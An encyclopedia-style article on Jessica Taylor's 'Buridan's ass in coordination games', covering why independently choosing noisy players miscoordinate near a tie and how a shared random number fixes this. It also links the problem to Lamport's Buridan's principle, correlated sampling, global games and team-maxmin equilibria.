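# Buridan's ass in coordination games

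## The task of choosing the same action, and the puzzle of Buridan's ass

Buridan's ass in coordination games is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions. Two players want the same thing, and they get it only if both choose the same one of two actions. Each player sees how good the actions are, but with a small error that the other player doesn't share. If one action is clearly better, the errors do no harm. If the two are almost equally good, the errors may lead the players to choose different actions and get nothing, even though either action would have worked if both had chosen it.

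Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the problem in *Buridan's ass in coordination games*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 16 July 2018. She proved that if the players act independently, no plan they agree on beforehand does well in every case, but that such a plan exists if both can see the same random number. The name comes from an old puzzle about a donkey that starves between two bales of hay. The players' problem rests mostly on the same mathematics as the donkey's.

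### The rules of the game

The actions are X and Y. If both players choose X, each receives a payoff of 1. If both choose Y, each receives u, a number between 0 and 2. If they choose differently, each receives 0.

| | Player 2 chooses X | Player 2 chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses X** | 1 | 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses Y** | 0 | u |

Game theorists call this a common-payoff game because all players receive the same payoff. They therefore have no conflict of interest and no reason to bluff. They can fail only by both picking the worse action or by miscoordinating, which means choosing different actions.

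The players may talk for as long as they like before they know anything about u. Once they learn something about it, they can no longer communicate, and they choose simultaneously. If each of them learned u exactly, they would agree beforehand to choose X when u is below 1 and Y otherwise, and would always collect the larger of 1 and u. At u = 1, the tie point, both actions are equally good as long as the players match.

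Taylor then adds noise. Instead of seeing u itself, each player sees a number drawn independently from the range u − ε to u + ε, with every value equally likely. The noise width ε (epsilon) is the largest possible error in an observation. If ε is 0.1 and u is 1.02, player 1 might see 0.97 and player 2 might see 1.08. Under the plan above, player 1 then picks X, player 2 picks Y, and they get 0 when they could have got 1.02.

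The players agree in advance on a pair of policies. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each observation. The plan in the example is a threshold policy, which chooses Y if the observed value is above a fixed number and X otherwise. Other policies are random. For example, a player who sees 1.05 might choose Y with probability 0.7. For these policies, the source of randomness matters. Under independent randomization, each player uses a source that is independent of the other's. Shared randomness is a random number that all players see and that is independent of u, such as the result of a coin tossed in front of them.

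When players choose at random, the natural score is expected utility, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. At the tie point, two players who toss separate fair coins match half the time, so their expected payoff is 0.5. If they shared one coin, they would always match, and their expected payoff would be 1.

Taylor judges a pair of policies by its worst-case loss, which is the largest gap, over all values of u, between the best possible payoff and the expected payoff. For instance, players who agree to always choose X never mismatch, but if u is 2 they get 1 when they could have got 2, so their worst-case loss is 1. This is a strict measure, and several readers objected to it in the comments, but her proofs use it.

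Taylor chose such a small game because she expected progress in decision theory to come from very simple problems. A proof that every solution to a simple problem must have a certain property narrows down what a general theory can look like. The game was part of a longer plan to first solve cooperative problems in which players reason about each other, then extend the solution to players with different goals, and after that to agents that are part of the world they reason about and can't work out every consequence of what they know. In July 2018 she considered even the first stage unsolved.

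### The donkey between two bales

A hungry ass stands exactly midway between two equal bales of hay. It has no reason to prefer one, so it goes to neither and starves. The story is named after Jean Buridan, who taught philosophy in Paris in the fourteenth century, but he probably never told it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Buridan*, the example appears nowhere in his writings, and versions of it go back at least to Aristotle. The entry's likeliest explanation is that later critics used the ass to mock his account of free choice. He held that the will can put off a decision for as long as the goodness of an option remains in doubt, and an ass that did this for long enough would starve.

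Philosophers treated the puzzle as one about reasons and free will. In *Buridan's Principle*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (2012) instead treats the ass as a physical object and needs only one assumption about it, continuity. One quantity depends continuously on another if a small enough change in the second produces only a small change in the first. A quantity that changes continuously from one value to another must pass through every value in between (the intermediate value theorem). For example, water that warms from 20 to 80 degrees is at 50 degrees at some moment.

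Suppose one bale is at position 0, the other is at position 1, and the ass starts at some point x from 0 to 1. Let A<sub>t</sub>(x) be the ass's position at a fixed deadline t. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so A<sub>t</sub>(0) = 0 and A<sub>t</sub>(1) = 1. Lamport assumes that the laws of physics make A<sub>t</sub>(x) a continuous function of x. As x increases from 0 to 1, the final position must therefore also get from 0 to 1 without jumping, so for some starting points the ass is still strictly between the bales at the deadline.

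If the ass is at 0.5 at the deadline after starting from one point, then it is near 0.5, and still not at a bale, after starting from any point close enough to that one. So there is a range of starting points, possibly very small, from which the ass doesn't reach the hay by the deadline. This is true for any deadline, so if the deadline is longer than an ass can live without food, there are starting points from which it starves.

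Imagine a simplified ass that heads for the nearer bale, with its distance from the midpoint doubling every second. If it starts off centre by a thousandth of the distance between the bales, it reaches the hay in about 9 seconds. Starting a millionth off centre takes about 19 seconds, and a billionth about 29. Each of these times is finite, but no single deadline covers every start. However, the fatal range, meaning the starting points from which the ass starves before reaching the hay, shrinks very fast as the deadline lengthens. For a deadline of one minute, it is less than a billionth of a billionth of the distance between the bales. This fits Lamport's explanation that nobody finds dead asses between bales of hay because the fatal range is so small that the chance of putting an ass in it is negligible, even for someone who tries.

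Lamport concludes from this that nothing can make a discrete decision within a bounded time if the decision is based on an input with a continuous range of values. He calls this Buridan's principle. A decision is discrete if its possible outcomes are separate, like two bales, with no acceptable outcome between them.

His second example has a much shorter deadline. A driver stops at an unguarded railway crossing and must either cross ahead of the train or wait for it to pass. Suppose the train reaches the crossing at time 0. A car that reaches the stop sign long before then is on the far side of the track at time 0, while a car that arrives after time 0 is still on the near side. If the car's position at time 0 varies continuously with its arrival time, some arrival time in between puts the car in the middle of the track at time 0. Because the track has width, a whole range of arrival times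 puts the car on it.

Lamport argues that a sane person could drive in front of a train out of indecision. The driver starts to cross, hesitates, and switches back and forth between the brake and the accelerator. Many drivers have experienced a mild form of this when a traffic light is changing. A crossing gate makes the accident less likely but can't rule it out, because the gate may come down on a hesitating driver's car and slow it enough that the train hits it. A rule of always waiting for the train would remove the decision, but no driver will sit at a crossing for an hour because a train is due in an hour.

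### Two escapes, and what the argument rests on

Lamport reports that people hearing of the principle for the first time usually don't believe it and propose ways around it. The most common proposal is that a driver who can't tell whether it is safe to cross should stop. But the driver must then decide whether he is undecided. Hesitation comes in degrees, so there is a borderline between being unsure and being just sure enough to go, and the same argument applies there. Adding a rule for that borderline creates another one. A built-in preference doesn't solve the problem either. In the LessWrong essay *Events of Low Probability*, the ass prefers the right-hand bale, but this only moves the sticking point to the left of centre, where the preference exactly balances the pull of the nearer hay. Lamport's argument doesn't depend on how the ass or the driver decides, so no change to the decision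 procedure can get around it.

Lamport argues that random noise would not guarantee the ass's escape either. The common argument that it would compares the ass to a ball on a knife edge, which tiny vibrations always tip off. Lamport agrees that random vibrations make it impossible to starve the ass deliberately, since nobody can find the exact position from which it would starve and hold it there, but they don't prevent it from starving by accident. If the ball lands near the edge at random, a vibration is as likely to keep it up as to knock it down. In classical physics, moreover, randomness is only ignorance of detail. Someone who knew the position and speed of every atom could predict each vibration, and the final position would still depend continuously on where everything started.

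Quantum mechanics is harder to dismiss, because some quantum measurements yield one of two results and nothing in between. Lamport believes that the principle survives here too, but admits he has no general argument. He works through one case, a device that reads a signal by sending an electron past magnets, which deflect it up or down into one of two detectors. To get an answer by a deadline, the experimenter must start the electron inside a bounded region. The uncertainty principle implies that there is then no upper limit on how fast the electron may be moving. It therefore has a small probability of flying past too quickly for the magnets to deflect it into either detector, in which case it passes between them.

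The argument depends on continuity, which has good but incomplete support. Continuity is a theorem for systems that obey ordinary differential equations, under reasonable conditions. Lamport knows of no equally general result for partial differential equations, which physicists use for fluids and fields. Experiments can't settle the matter, because every measurement has finite precision and continuity is a statement about limits. Nor can anyone observe an unbounded delay, since a device that fails to decide within a week might still always decide within a year. Lamport compares the principle to Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses. No measurement can show that an orbit is exactly an ellipse, but the law's predictions are a good approximation of what astronomers measure.

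Buridan's principle can be read as a warning that some decisions will, on rare occasions, take far longer than anyone expects. Computer engineers learned this from arbiters, the circuits that turn a continuous signal into a yes or a no. The evidence about people is thinner. In his notes on *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport describes a psychology paper on how long subjects take to choose between two nearly equal alternatives. The paper's formula went to infinity as the difference went to zero, and the data fitted it perfectly, but the author drew a curve with a finite peak through the points and never mentioned the infinity. Lamport leaves open whether such indecision causes real accidents at railway crossings. The probability is very small, but nobody knows if that means once a year or once in an eon.

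Lamport wrote the paper in 1984. *Science* rejected it after one reviewer found it of major philosophical importance and another suspected it was an elaborate joke. He gave up on *Nature* after a long correspondence with its editors. *Foundations of Physics* published the paper in 2012. Six years later, Taylor used the example of Buridan's ass without citing Lamport, and one commenter noted the missing citation.

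Lamport's paper also contains an example closer to Taylor's game than the ass is. Two people walk towards each other and must pass on the left or on the right. Lamport observes that they will stop before they collide but may take arbitrarily long to get past one another. The walkers lose time, but they can keep trying. Taylor's players have no clock and only one move, so they risk failing to match at all. Taylor calls their difficulty essentially the same as the ass's, and she is right about the cause, since nothing favours either action at the tie point. The harm is different, because a lone chooser at the tie point could toss a coin and lose nothing, while two players who each toss a coin will mismatch half the time.

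## Why separate decisions fail near the tie

The obvious plan is a threshold policy at 1, where each player chooses Y if the number they see is above 1 and X otherwise. Suppose the noise width ε is 0.1 and u is 1.05. Each player sees a number between 0.95 and 1.15. Three quarters of that range is above 1, so each player chooses Y with probability 0.75. Because the errors are independent, both choose Y with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, and both choose X with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The payoff is 1.05 if both choose Y and 1 if both choose X, so the expected payoff is about 0.65.

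| u | Chance that each player chooses Y | Chance that they match | Expected payoff | Best possible payoff | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1.05 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.65 | 1.05 | 0.40 |
| 1.20 | 1 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0 |

All the losses occur between u = 0.9 and u = 1.1. At u = 1.2, neither player can observe a value below 1.1, so both always choose Y. Better instruments would narrow the range of losses, to between 0.999 and 1.001 if ε = 0.001. But at the tie, u = 1, an observation is as likely to land above 1 as below it, however small the errors are, so the expected payoff there stays at 0.5.

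Moving the threshold makes things worse. If both players switch at 1.5, each is equally likely to choose X or Y at u = 1.5, so they expect 0.625 when they could have had 1.5. Different thresholds are even worse. If player 1 switches at 0.9 and player 2 at 1.1, then at u = 1 player 1 always chooses Y and player 2 always chooses X, so they get nothing.

### The proof that every independent plan fails somewhere

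Taylor proved in Claim 1 of *Buridan’s ass in coordination games* that cleverer plans can't do much better. If the players choose independently given what they see, then for every pair of policies there is some u from 0 to 2 at which their expected payoff is at most max(1, u) − 0.5. Here max(1, u), the larger of 1 and u, is the most the players could get, so every independent plan has a worst-case loss of at least 0.5.

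Most of the proof concerns player 1. Let p(u) be the probability that player 1 chooses Y when the true value is u. This is the policy's probability of Y averaged over all the observations u can produce, from u − ε to u + ε. The average is continuous in u even if the policy itself jumps, because a small change in u shifts the range of observations only slightly. If ε is 0.1 and u rises from 1 to 1.01, the range moves from 0.9–1.1 to 0.91–1.11. The old and new ranges share 95% of their length, so p(u) can change by at most 0.05, whatever the policy is. In general, a change of size d in u changes p(u) by at most d/(2ε).

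Suppose that when u is 0, player 1 chooses Y with probability p(0) of at least 0.5. The players could get 1 by both choosing X, but if player 1 chooses Y, they get 0 whatever player 2 does. Their expected payoff is therefore at most 0.5, which is 0.5 less than the best possible.

Suppose instead that p(2) is at most 0.5. When u is 2, the players could get 2. But Player 1 chooses X at least half the time, and then they get at most 1. Their expected payoff is therefore at most 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, which is again at least 0.5 less than they could get.

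In the only remaining case, p(u) is below 0.5 at u = 0 and above 0.5 at u = 2. By the intermediate value theorem, it equals exactly 0.5 at some u in between. At that value, player 2 matches player 1 with probability 0.5, no matter how player 2 chooses. The players therefore expect at most half of max(1, u), so they lose at least the other half, which is at least 0.5 because max(1, u) is at least 1.

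The argument requires player 2 only to choose independently of player 1 once u is fixed. Even if player 2 saw u perfectly, the plan would still fail, because nobody can reliably match a partner who is equally likely to make either choice. Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, found something similar with trained AI agents. Their agents had to pull the same one of three levers after each saw the levers' rewards with its own random error. When one agent had a clearer view than the other, the pair did only about as well as if both had the worse view. Training the agents with partners of varying accuracy made little difference in the one-round game, where they could not exchange information. These scores are averages over many random games, so they illustrate the difficulty but do not test the worst case.

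Learning theorists use the same step to study whether a program would reach the same answer twice. One such program looks at many tosses of a coin, then accepts or rejects a claim about the coin's bias. A proof in *Replicability in High Dimensional Statistics* (2024) fixes the program's internal random numbers and finds a bias at which it accepts with probability exactly one half. Two runs on fresh tosses of that coin then disagree half the time. According to *Replicability and stability in learning* (2023), for many learning tasks no method makes two runs agree with probability arbitrarily close to 1 unless the runs share their random numbers.

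### What a coin flip costs a pair

Claim 1 implies that the simple threshold is close to the best independent plan. For ε = 0.1, the threshold's worst-case loss is about 0.503, at a value of u just above 1, so even the best use of private coin flips could reduce this loss by at most 0.003. By contrast, always choosing X can lose 1.

Private coins can also cause miscoordination at values of u where the threshold policy works perfectly. Suppose each player's probability of choosing Y rises linearly from 0 at an observation of 0.5 to 1 at an observation of 1.5. At u = 1.2, each player then chooses Y with probability 0.7, and their expected payoff is about 0.68, compared with 1.2 under the threshold policy.

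A single agent with the same noisy instrument loses far less. Suppose it uses a threshold at 1 and receives the payoff of the action it picks. When u is near 1, it often picks the worse action, but the two payoffs are then almost equal. Its worst-case loss is ε/8, or 0.0125 in this example, about a fortieth of the pair's. This loss shrinks to zero as the instrument improves, while the pair's never falls below 0.5.

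If the players at the tie point shift gradually from both choosing X to both choosing Y, each raising the probability of Y from 0 to 1, their expected payoff falls from 1 to 0.5 before it recovers. Taylor described a valley of bad policies between decent policies and good ones. She expected it to hinder attempts in decision theory to show that a plan is best for the group just because each player's own choices meet some test of optimality.

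### Continuity and independent noise

As Taylor notes, the proof requires only that p(u) be continuous, and noise is one possible source of that continuity. If both players see u exactly, the threshold policy never fails, because p(u) jumps from 0 to 1 at the tie point without passing through 0.5. But if their policies are continuous in u and they randomize independently, Claim 1 holds without noise.

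Lamport's argument that physical devices respond continuously to their inputs is one reason to expect such policies, and economists have another. Morris and Yang (2021), in *Coordination and Continuous Stochastic Choice*, study players who pay for information before deciding whether to invest. A policy that jumps requires the player to tell apart states of the world that are arbitrarily close together. If this is impossible at any price, only continuous policies are available. An equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player gains by departing alone. Morris and Yang show that in their games, the restriction to continuous policies leaves a single equilibrium as information becomes cheap, whereas several can survive if nearby states are easy to tell apart. Their result concerns which action players settle on, not how often players mismatch near the switching point.

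People don't always choose continuously. *Discontinuous and continuous stochastic choice and coordination in the lab* (Goryunov and Rigos, 2022) reports a two-player investment game in which a minimal change in the visual display prompted participants towards continuous or discontinuous policies. Average behaviour fitted the equilibrium that is safer for someone unsure of the other player when policies were continuous, but was closer to the equilibrium that pays more when they were discontinuous.

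Independent noise causes the same failure even when the agents' rules are perfectly sharp. A computer can compare a stored number with 1 and get the same answer every time. But if two computers read the number from separate sensors, the sensors' errors make p(u) continuous, and neither a sharper rule nor more computing power changes that.

This argument requires the players' errors to be separate. If both players see the same reading from a faulty gauge and use a threshold at 1, they always match. They sometimes match on the worse action, but only when u is within ε of 1, and their worst-case loss is 0.0125, the same as a single agent's. The last step of the proof no longer applies, because player 2 now does whatever player 1 does. Almost all of the loss with separate errors therefore comes from the difference between what the players see, and very little comes from inaccuracy alone.

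### An experiment with people

Two people who see the same number may judge it differently. Frydman and Nunnari (2025), in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, recruited 300 people online for 300 rounds of an investment game, with a new random partner in each round. A player who didn't invest received θ (theta) points whatever the partner did, and both players saw θ on their screens. A player who invested received 63 points if the partner also invested and 47 if not. When θ was between 47 and 63, each player did best by matching the partner's choice. The players never learned what their partners had chosen, and the researchers paid them for one round picked at random.

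Frydman and Nunnari reasoned that a person can read "58" without error and still have only a fuzzy sense of how it compares with a cutoff. In their model, this fuzziness leads players to invest when θ seems to be below 55, the average of 47 and 63. The model also predicts that people used to a wider spread of values will have a fuzzier sense of θ. The researchers therefore drew θ from a narrow distribution for half the participants and from a wide one for the rest, both centred on 55, and compared the two groups' choices at the same values, from 47 to 63.

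In both groups, the share of people investing fell gradually as θ rose. Each extra point of θ lowered the chance of investing by about 6.2 percentage points in the narrow group and 4.0 in the wide group. Partners matched in 63.8% of games in the narrow group and 60.5% in the wide group, and they matched least often when θ was near 55. The difference in matching is small, but it is in the predicted direction and unlikely to be due to chance.

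Some mismatches could come from doubts about the partner rather than from misjudging θ. To separate the two, Frydman and Nunnari had 100 new people play with the wide range of values against a computer, and told them that it would invest only when θ was below 55. These players departed from the computer's rule in 15.2% of their choices, compared with 31.8% in the wide group that had played against humans. The researchers conclude that imprecise perception caused about half of the noise in the original game, though they warn that the exact share may not carry over to other settings.

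Inattention may account for part of that half. In the first experiment, the right choice didn't depend on the partner when θ was below 47 or above 63, yet people still chose wrongly in 8.5% of the low rounds and 12.8% of the high ones. The researchers treat these errors as consistent with their model, but bored participants would make them too.

The experiment doesn't test Claim 1, because its game differs from Taylor's. It isn't a common-payoff game, since a player who doesn't invest gets θ whatever the partner does. At θ = 55, a player who invests alone gets only 8 points less than by not investing. That value isn't a tie point either, because two investors get 63 each there and two non-investors get 55. The participants also had no chance to agree on a plan. The experiment does support one of the premises, however. People who saw the same number chose as if each had seen it with a private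 error, so showing both players one number may not be enough to make a threshold policy safe for them.

### Indecision and miscoordination

Lamport's principle and Claim 1 both depend on a continuous quantity that must pass through a middle value. This quantity is the ass's position in Lamport's principle and a probability in Taylor's proof. Taylor's theorem is about players who follow the plan without doubt and act on time but still mismatch, so it doesn't imply that anyone hesitates. The even split describes only how their errors might be distributed.

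More time therefore helps an arbiter but not Taylor's players. Lamport explains that computer designers protect their machines by giving an arbiter longer to settle. For example, the computer can decide whether to interrupt a program after the third following instruction instead of after the current one. In a well-designed circuit, the chance that the arbiter is still undecided falls exponentially with time. Taylor's players have already decided, and using the extra time to take more accurate readings would only narrow the range of bad values around the tie point.

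Inside a computer, indecision in one circuit can cause miscoordination among others. In Lamport's example, zero volts represent a 0 and five volts a 1, and an arbiter that hasn't settled in time may put 2.5 volts on a wire. Some circuits may read this as a 0 and others as a 1, and the machine then behaves unpredictably.

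## How a shared random number restores agreement

Suppose that before they choose, both players also see a random number R, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and is independent of u and of their errors. In *Buridan’s ass in coordination games*, Taylor gives both players the same rule. A player who observes V chooses Y if R is below

f(V) = (V − (1 − √ε)) / (2√ε)

and X otherwise. The function f is a ramp that rises in a straight line from 0 at V = 1 − √ε to 1 at V = 1 + √ε. A player whose observation lies below the ramp always chooses X, and one whose observation lies above it always chooses Y.

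If ε is 0.01, the ramp runs from 0.9 to 1.1. Suppose player 1 sees 1.004 and player 2 sees 0.997. Then f is 0.52 for player 1 and 0.485 for player 2. They both choose Y if R is below 0.485 and both choose X if R is 0.52 or more. They mismatch only if R lands in between, which happens 3.5% of the time. Under the threshold policy at 1, the same two observations always produce a mismatch.

R effectively sets one threshold for both players. Choosing Y when R is below f(V) is the same as choosing Y when V is above 1 − √ε + 2√ε × R. With ε = 0.01, an R of 0.2 sets the threshold at 0.94 and an R of 0.9 sets it at 1.08. The players miscoordinate only if the threshold falls between their two observations. The observations are at most 0.02 apart, while the threshold can be anywhere in a range of length 0.2. At the tie point the players mismatch about 3.3% of the time, so their expected payoff is 0.967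 instead of 0.5.

Each player still chooses Y with probability 0.5 at the tie point, but Claim 1 no longer applies because the two choices are not independent. R also removes the valley of bad policies, because if both players choose Y whenever R is below p, their expected payoff at the tie point stays at 1 as they gradually raise p from 0 to 1.

### The guarantee and its proof

Taylor's Claim 2 is that players using this rule have an expected payoff of at least max(1, u) − 2√ε − ε, whatever u is. The proof first bounds the chance of a mismatch. The two observations differ by at most 2ε, and f rises by 1/(2√ε) per unit, so the two values of f differ by at most √ε. The players therefore mismatch with probability at most √ε.

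If u is at least 1 + √ε + ε, both players observe at least 1 + √ε, so they always choose Y and lose nothing. If u is between 1 and 1 + √ε + ε, they match with probability at least 1 − √ε and get at least 1 when they do, so their expected payoff is at least 1 − √ε. The best possible payoff is below 1 + √ε + ε, so they lose less than 2√ε + ε.

Taylor's proof treats values of u below 1 in the same way, but it skips a step there. It assumes that matching gives each player at least 1, although matching on Y gives only u. The claim still holds, because a player chooses Y only after observing more than 1 − √ε, which requires u to be above 1 − √ε − ε. For such u, the players' expected payoff is at least (1 − √ε)(1 − √ε − ε), which is more than 1 − 2√ε − ε. For any smaller u, both choose X and get 1.

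The proof uses only the maximum size of the errors and their independence from R. The errors need not be uniform or independent of each other.

For ε = 0.01, Claim 2 bounds the loss at 0.21, but the actual worst-case loss is about 0.047, at u near 1.05. The gap matters more for larger errors. For ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.73, which is not useful because a plain threshold loses only 0.503. The rule's actual worst-case loss is about 0.15, much lower than the threshold's.

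The width of the ramp is a compromise. A wider range of thresholds makes it less likely that the threshold falls between the two observations, but more likely that both players choose the worse action. If the thresholds run from 1 − w to 1 + w, Taylor's argument bounds the loss by ε/w + w + ε. This is smallest when w = √ε, which is where the square root comes from. The actual losses for ε = 0.01 show the same trade-off:

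| Range of thresholds | Chance of a mismatch at u = 1 | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.95 to 1.05 | 6.7% | 0.074 |
| 0.90 to 1.10 (Taylor's choice) | 3.3% | 0.047 |
| 0.84 to 1.16 | 2.1% | 0.042 |
| 0.60 to 1.40 | 0.8% | 0.059 |
| 0 to 2 | 0.3% | 0.13 |

A somewhat wider ramp than Taylor's would be slightly better, but the loss would still shrink in proportion to √ε.

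### More players and more actions

Taylor extends the method to any common-payoff game with finitely many players and actions. The players number all the joint actions, which are the combinations of one action per player. Each player then gives every joint action a probability proportional to exp(c × payoff), using the payoffs that player observes. This formula, called a softmax, gives better joint actions a higher probability, and the constant c sets how strongly. Each player lays the probabilities end to end as intervals between 0 and 1, finds the interval that contains R, and plays their own part of that joint action.

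In the two-action game with c = 10, suppose both players see a payoff of 1 for matching on X, but the first player sees 1.01 for matching on Y and the second sees 0.99. The interval for "both X" ends at about 0.475 for the first player and 0.525 for the second, so they disagree for about 5% of the values of R. The two mismatched joint actions also get intervals, but these cover less than 0.01% of the range.

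The constant c has the same role as the ramp's width. A large c makes bad joint actions rare but lets small errors move the intervals a long way. For n players and m joint actions, Taylor shows that the loss from using the softmax is at most m/(ec), where e is about 2.718, and that the probability that some player reads off a different joint action from the one the true payoffs would give is at most nm(exp(2cε) − 1). With the best choice of c, the total loss again shrinks in proportion to √ε.

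The guarantee weakens quickly as the team grows, because m is the number of joint actions. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 of them. If their payoffs lie between 0 and 1, Taylor's bound guarantees a loss below 0.1 only when ε is below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The method may do much better than its bound, but for large teams the theorem establishes little more than that the loss approaches 0 as ε does.

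### Correlated sampling

Computer scientists had already studied the step in which R makes two similar probability distributions produce the same choice, which they call correlated sampling. Two players each have their own distribution over the same options. They can use shared random numbers but can't communicate. Each must pick an option with exactly the probabilities in their own distribution, and they want to pick the same one as often as possible. How often they can agree depends on the total variation distance δ (delta), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the players' probabilities for each option.

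Players who could communicate would disagree with probability δ, which is the lowest probability possible. When there are only two options, players who share a single random number also disagree with probability δ. In the example with observations 1.004 and 0.997, the players choose Y with probabilities 0.52 and 0.485. The difference, δ, is 0.035, so they disagree exactly 3.5% of the time.

With more options, reading the choice off intervals can fail badly. Suppose one player gives probability 0.1 to each of options 1 to 10, and the other gives 0.1 to each of options 2 to 11. The distributions are close, with δ = 0.1, but the players never agree because every value of R gives the second player the option one higher than the first player's. For example, an R of 0.25 gives option 3 to the first player and option 4 to the second.

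The standard remedy comes from Holenstein's *Parallel Repetition*, which uses it in a proof about players who face many copies of a game at once. The players share a long random list in which each entry has an option and a number between 0 and 1. Each player goes down the list and stops at the first option whose probability in their own distribution is above the number beside it. Players with similar distributions usually stop at the same entry. They disagree with probability at most 2δ/(1 + δ), which is about 18% in the example with eleven options. If Taylor's players used this list instead of intervals, her bound on disagreement would no longer include the factor m.

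Bavarian, Ghazi and colleagues (2016), in *The Optimality of Correlated Sampling*, proved that no method has a better bound for all pairs of distributions. A later proof by Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, begins with a small case. Three players each toss a fair coin between two of three options, with a different pair of options for each player. No option is open to all three players, so at most two of them can agree, whatever the shared numbers are. Some two players must therefore agree at most a third of the time. They disagree at least two thirds of the time, which equals the bound 2δ/(1 + δ), since δ is 1/2 for those two players.

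Daliri and colleagues also analyse a method that never agrees less often than Holenstein's and reaches the optimum when there are two options. They apply it to language models. To save time, a small model can guess the next words of a large one, which then checks the guesses. In the usual version, replacing the small model can change the large model's text. If both models instead draw their words separately using the same random numbers, replacing the small model doesn't change the text.

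### Whether the random number needs an adversary

The main objection in the comments on Taylor's post is that R helps only against an adversary who chooses u and can't see R. One commenter asked why the players couldn't agree on R = 0.5 beforehand. That would put the threshold at 1, and Claim 1 would apply again. Any other fixed R has the same defect at a different value of u. If R is random, each value of u is bad for only a few values of R.

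The commenter replied that a random R also takes a single value in each game, and there is always some u that is bad for that value. This is true, but Claim 2 fixes u and averages over R. It doesn't matter which of the two numbers is determined first, provided that u doesn't depend on R. Someone who knew R could set u equal to the threshold, and the players would then mismatch half the time.

The objection is stronger if the players have a prior, meaning a probability distribution that describes their beliefs about u before they observe anything. Suppose every u between 0 and 2 is equally likely. The fixed threshold at 1 then loses about ε/3 on average, and Taylor's ramp loses about 5ε/12, or 0.0033 and 0.0042 for ε = 0.01. On average over u, the players mismatch equally often under both rules. R only spreads the mismatches over more values of u, and the ramp also makes both players choose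 the worse action more often.

Holenstein notes that if the players know how chance picks their inputs, some fixed value of the shared number R does at least as well as a random one, because an average can't exceed its largest term. Bayesian players, who maximize their average payoff under a prior, therefore never need R to be random, whatever their prior. They may do best to ignore their observations. For example, if u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1 and ε is 0.01, the threshold at 1 loses about 0.033 on average, while always choosing X loses 0.025.

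Claim 2 is still useful to Bayesian players. With ε = 0.01, the ramp loses at most about 0.047 at every u, so its average loss under any prior is also at most about 0.047. By Holenstein's argument, for every prior some fixed threshold does at least as well on average. The players need the prior only to find that threshold.

Taylor concedes in the post that Bayesian players need no randomness. She defends the guarantee for cases where an adversary chooses u, or where the environment is too hard to model for the players to find a threshold where ties are rare. Suppose the players set their threshold at 0.95 because they believe u is almost never near it. If u is actually 0.95 in every game, they lose about half of what they could have had each time, even without an adversary. With a fresh R in each game, they would lose less than 0.05 on average.

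Taylor compares this with quicksort, which sorts a list by picking one item as a pivot, dividing the rest into smaller and larger items, and sorting each part in the same way. A program that always uses the first item as the pivot is fast on shuffled lists but slow on lists that are already in order. For 1,000 sorted items it makes about 500,000 comparisons, while a program that picks its pivots at random makes about 11,000 on average. A program with an accurate prior over its inputs could do better, but random pivots are simpler, allow proofs, and work even if an adversary supplies the list. The comparison supports the use of randomness, but Taylor's players must also share the same random number, which a sorting program doesn't need to do.

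The commenters were right that R doesn't improve the average result when the players know the prior. But their claim that R helps only against an adversary is too narrow, because R also protects players whose prior is wrong. As one commenter pointed out, R wouldn't satisfy players who insist on a good result for every value of R as well as every u.

### Global games and teams with an opponent

Economists who study noisy coordination mostly assume a prior. In a global game, the payoffs are drawn at random from a known range, and each player observes them with a small error. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993), the founding paper, covers games with two players and two actions each. As the errors shrink to zero, players who rule out dominated strategies step by step must end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium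 where both players take the action that is best against a partner who is equally likely to take either action.

In Taylor's game, such a player expects 0.5 from X and u/2 from Y, so Y is risk-dominant exactly when u is above 1. Following risk dominance therefore means using the threshold policy at 1. This is consistent with Claim 1 because, under a smooth prior, the policy's average loss goes to zero as ε shrinks, even though its worst-case loss doesn't.

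Their theorem also wouldn't force Taylor's players to adopt that threshold. It requires that, for some possible payoffs, one action is best whatever the partner does, and this never happens when u is between 0 and 2. If both players always choose X, neither gains by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium. Taylor's players can also agree on a plan beforehand, so they don't need a theory to determine which equilibrium they play.

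*Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* shows that in global games with more players and actions, a single outcome still survives as the errors vanish, but which one may depend on how the errors are distributed. Taylor's guarantee holds for any errors up to ε.

Her worst-case measure is closer to the theory of teams that face an opponent. *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) studies players who share one payoff, randomize independently, and play against an adversary who gains whatever they lose. The team-maxmin equilibrium gives the team the highest payoff it can guarantee. In Taylor's game, the adversary would pick u to maximize the players' loss.

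*Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) gives an example of what such a team gains from shared randomness. Two teammates and an opponent each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, and the team wins 1 if all three match. If the teammates toss separate coins, they win a quarter of the time whatever the opponent does, and no other independent plan guarantees more. If they both follow one toss that the opponent can't see, they win half the time.

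Whether the teammates need a shared coin depends on who commits first. If the opponent must announce the probability of heads in advance, the teammates can both choose the likelier side and win at least half the time without one. If the teammates must commit first and randomize independently, they can guarantee winning only a quarter of the time. Farina shows that the order makes no difference when they share randomness. The dispute about priors depends on the same thing, because a known prior in Taylor's game corresponds to an opponent who commits first. This is why Bayesian players can do without R.

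Shared randomness can help larger teams far more. Basilico, Celli and colleagues proved in *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016) that it can multiply the payoff a team can guarantee by up to m<sup>n−2</sup>, where m is here the number of actions per player and n is the number of players, including the opponent. This factor is 2 in Farina's game and can reach 1,000 for four teammates with ten actions each.

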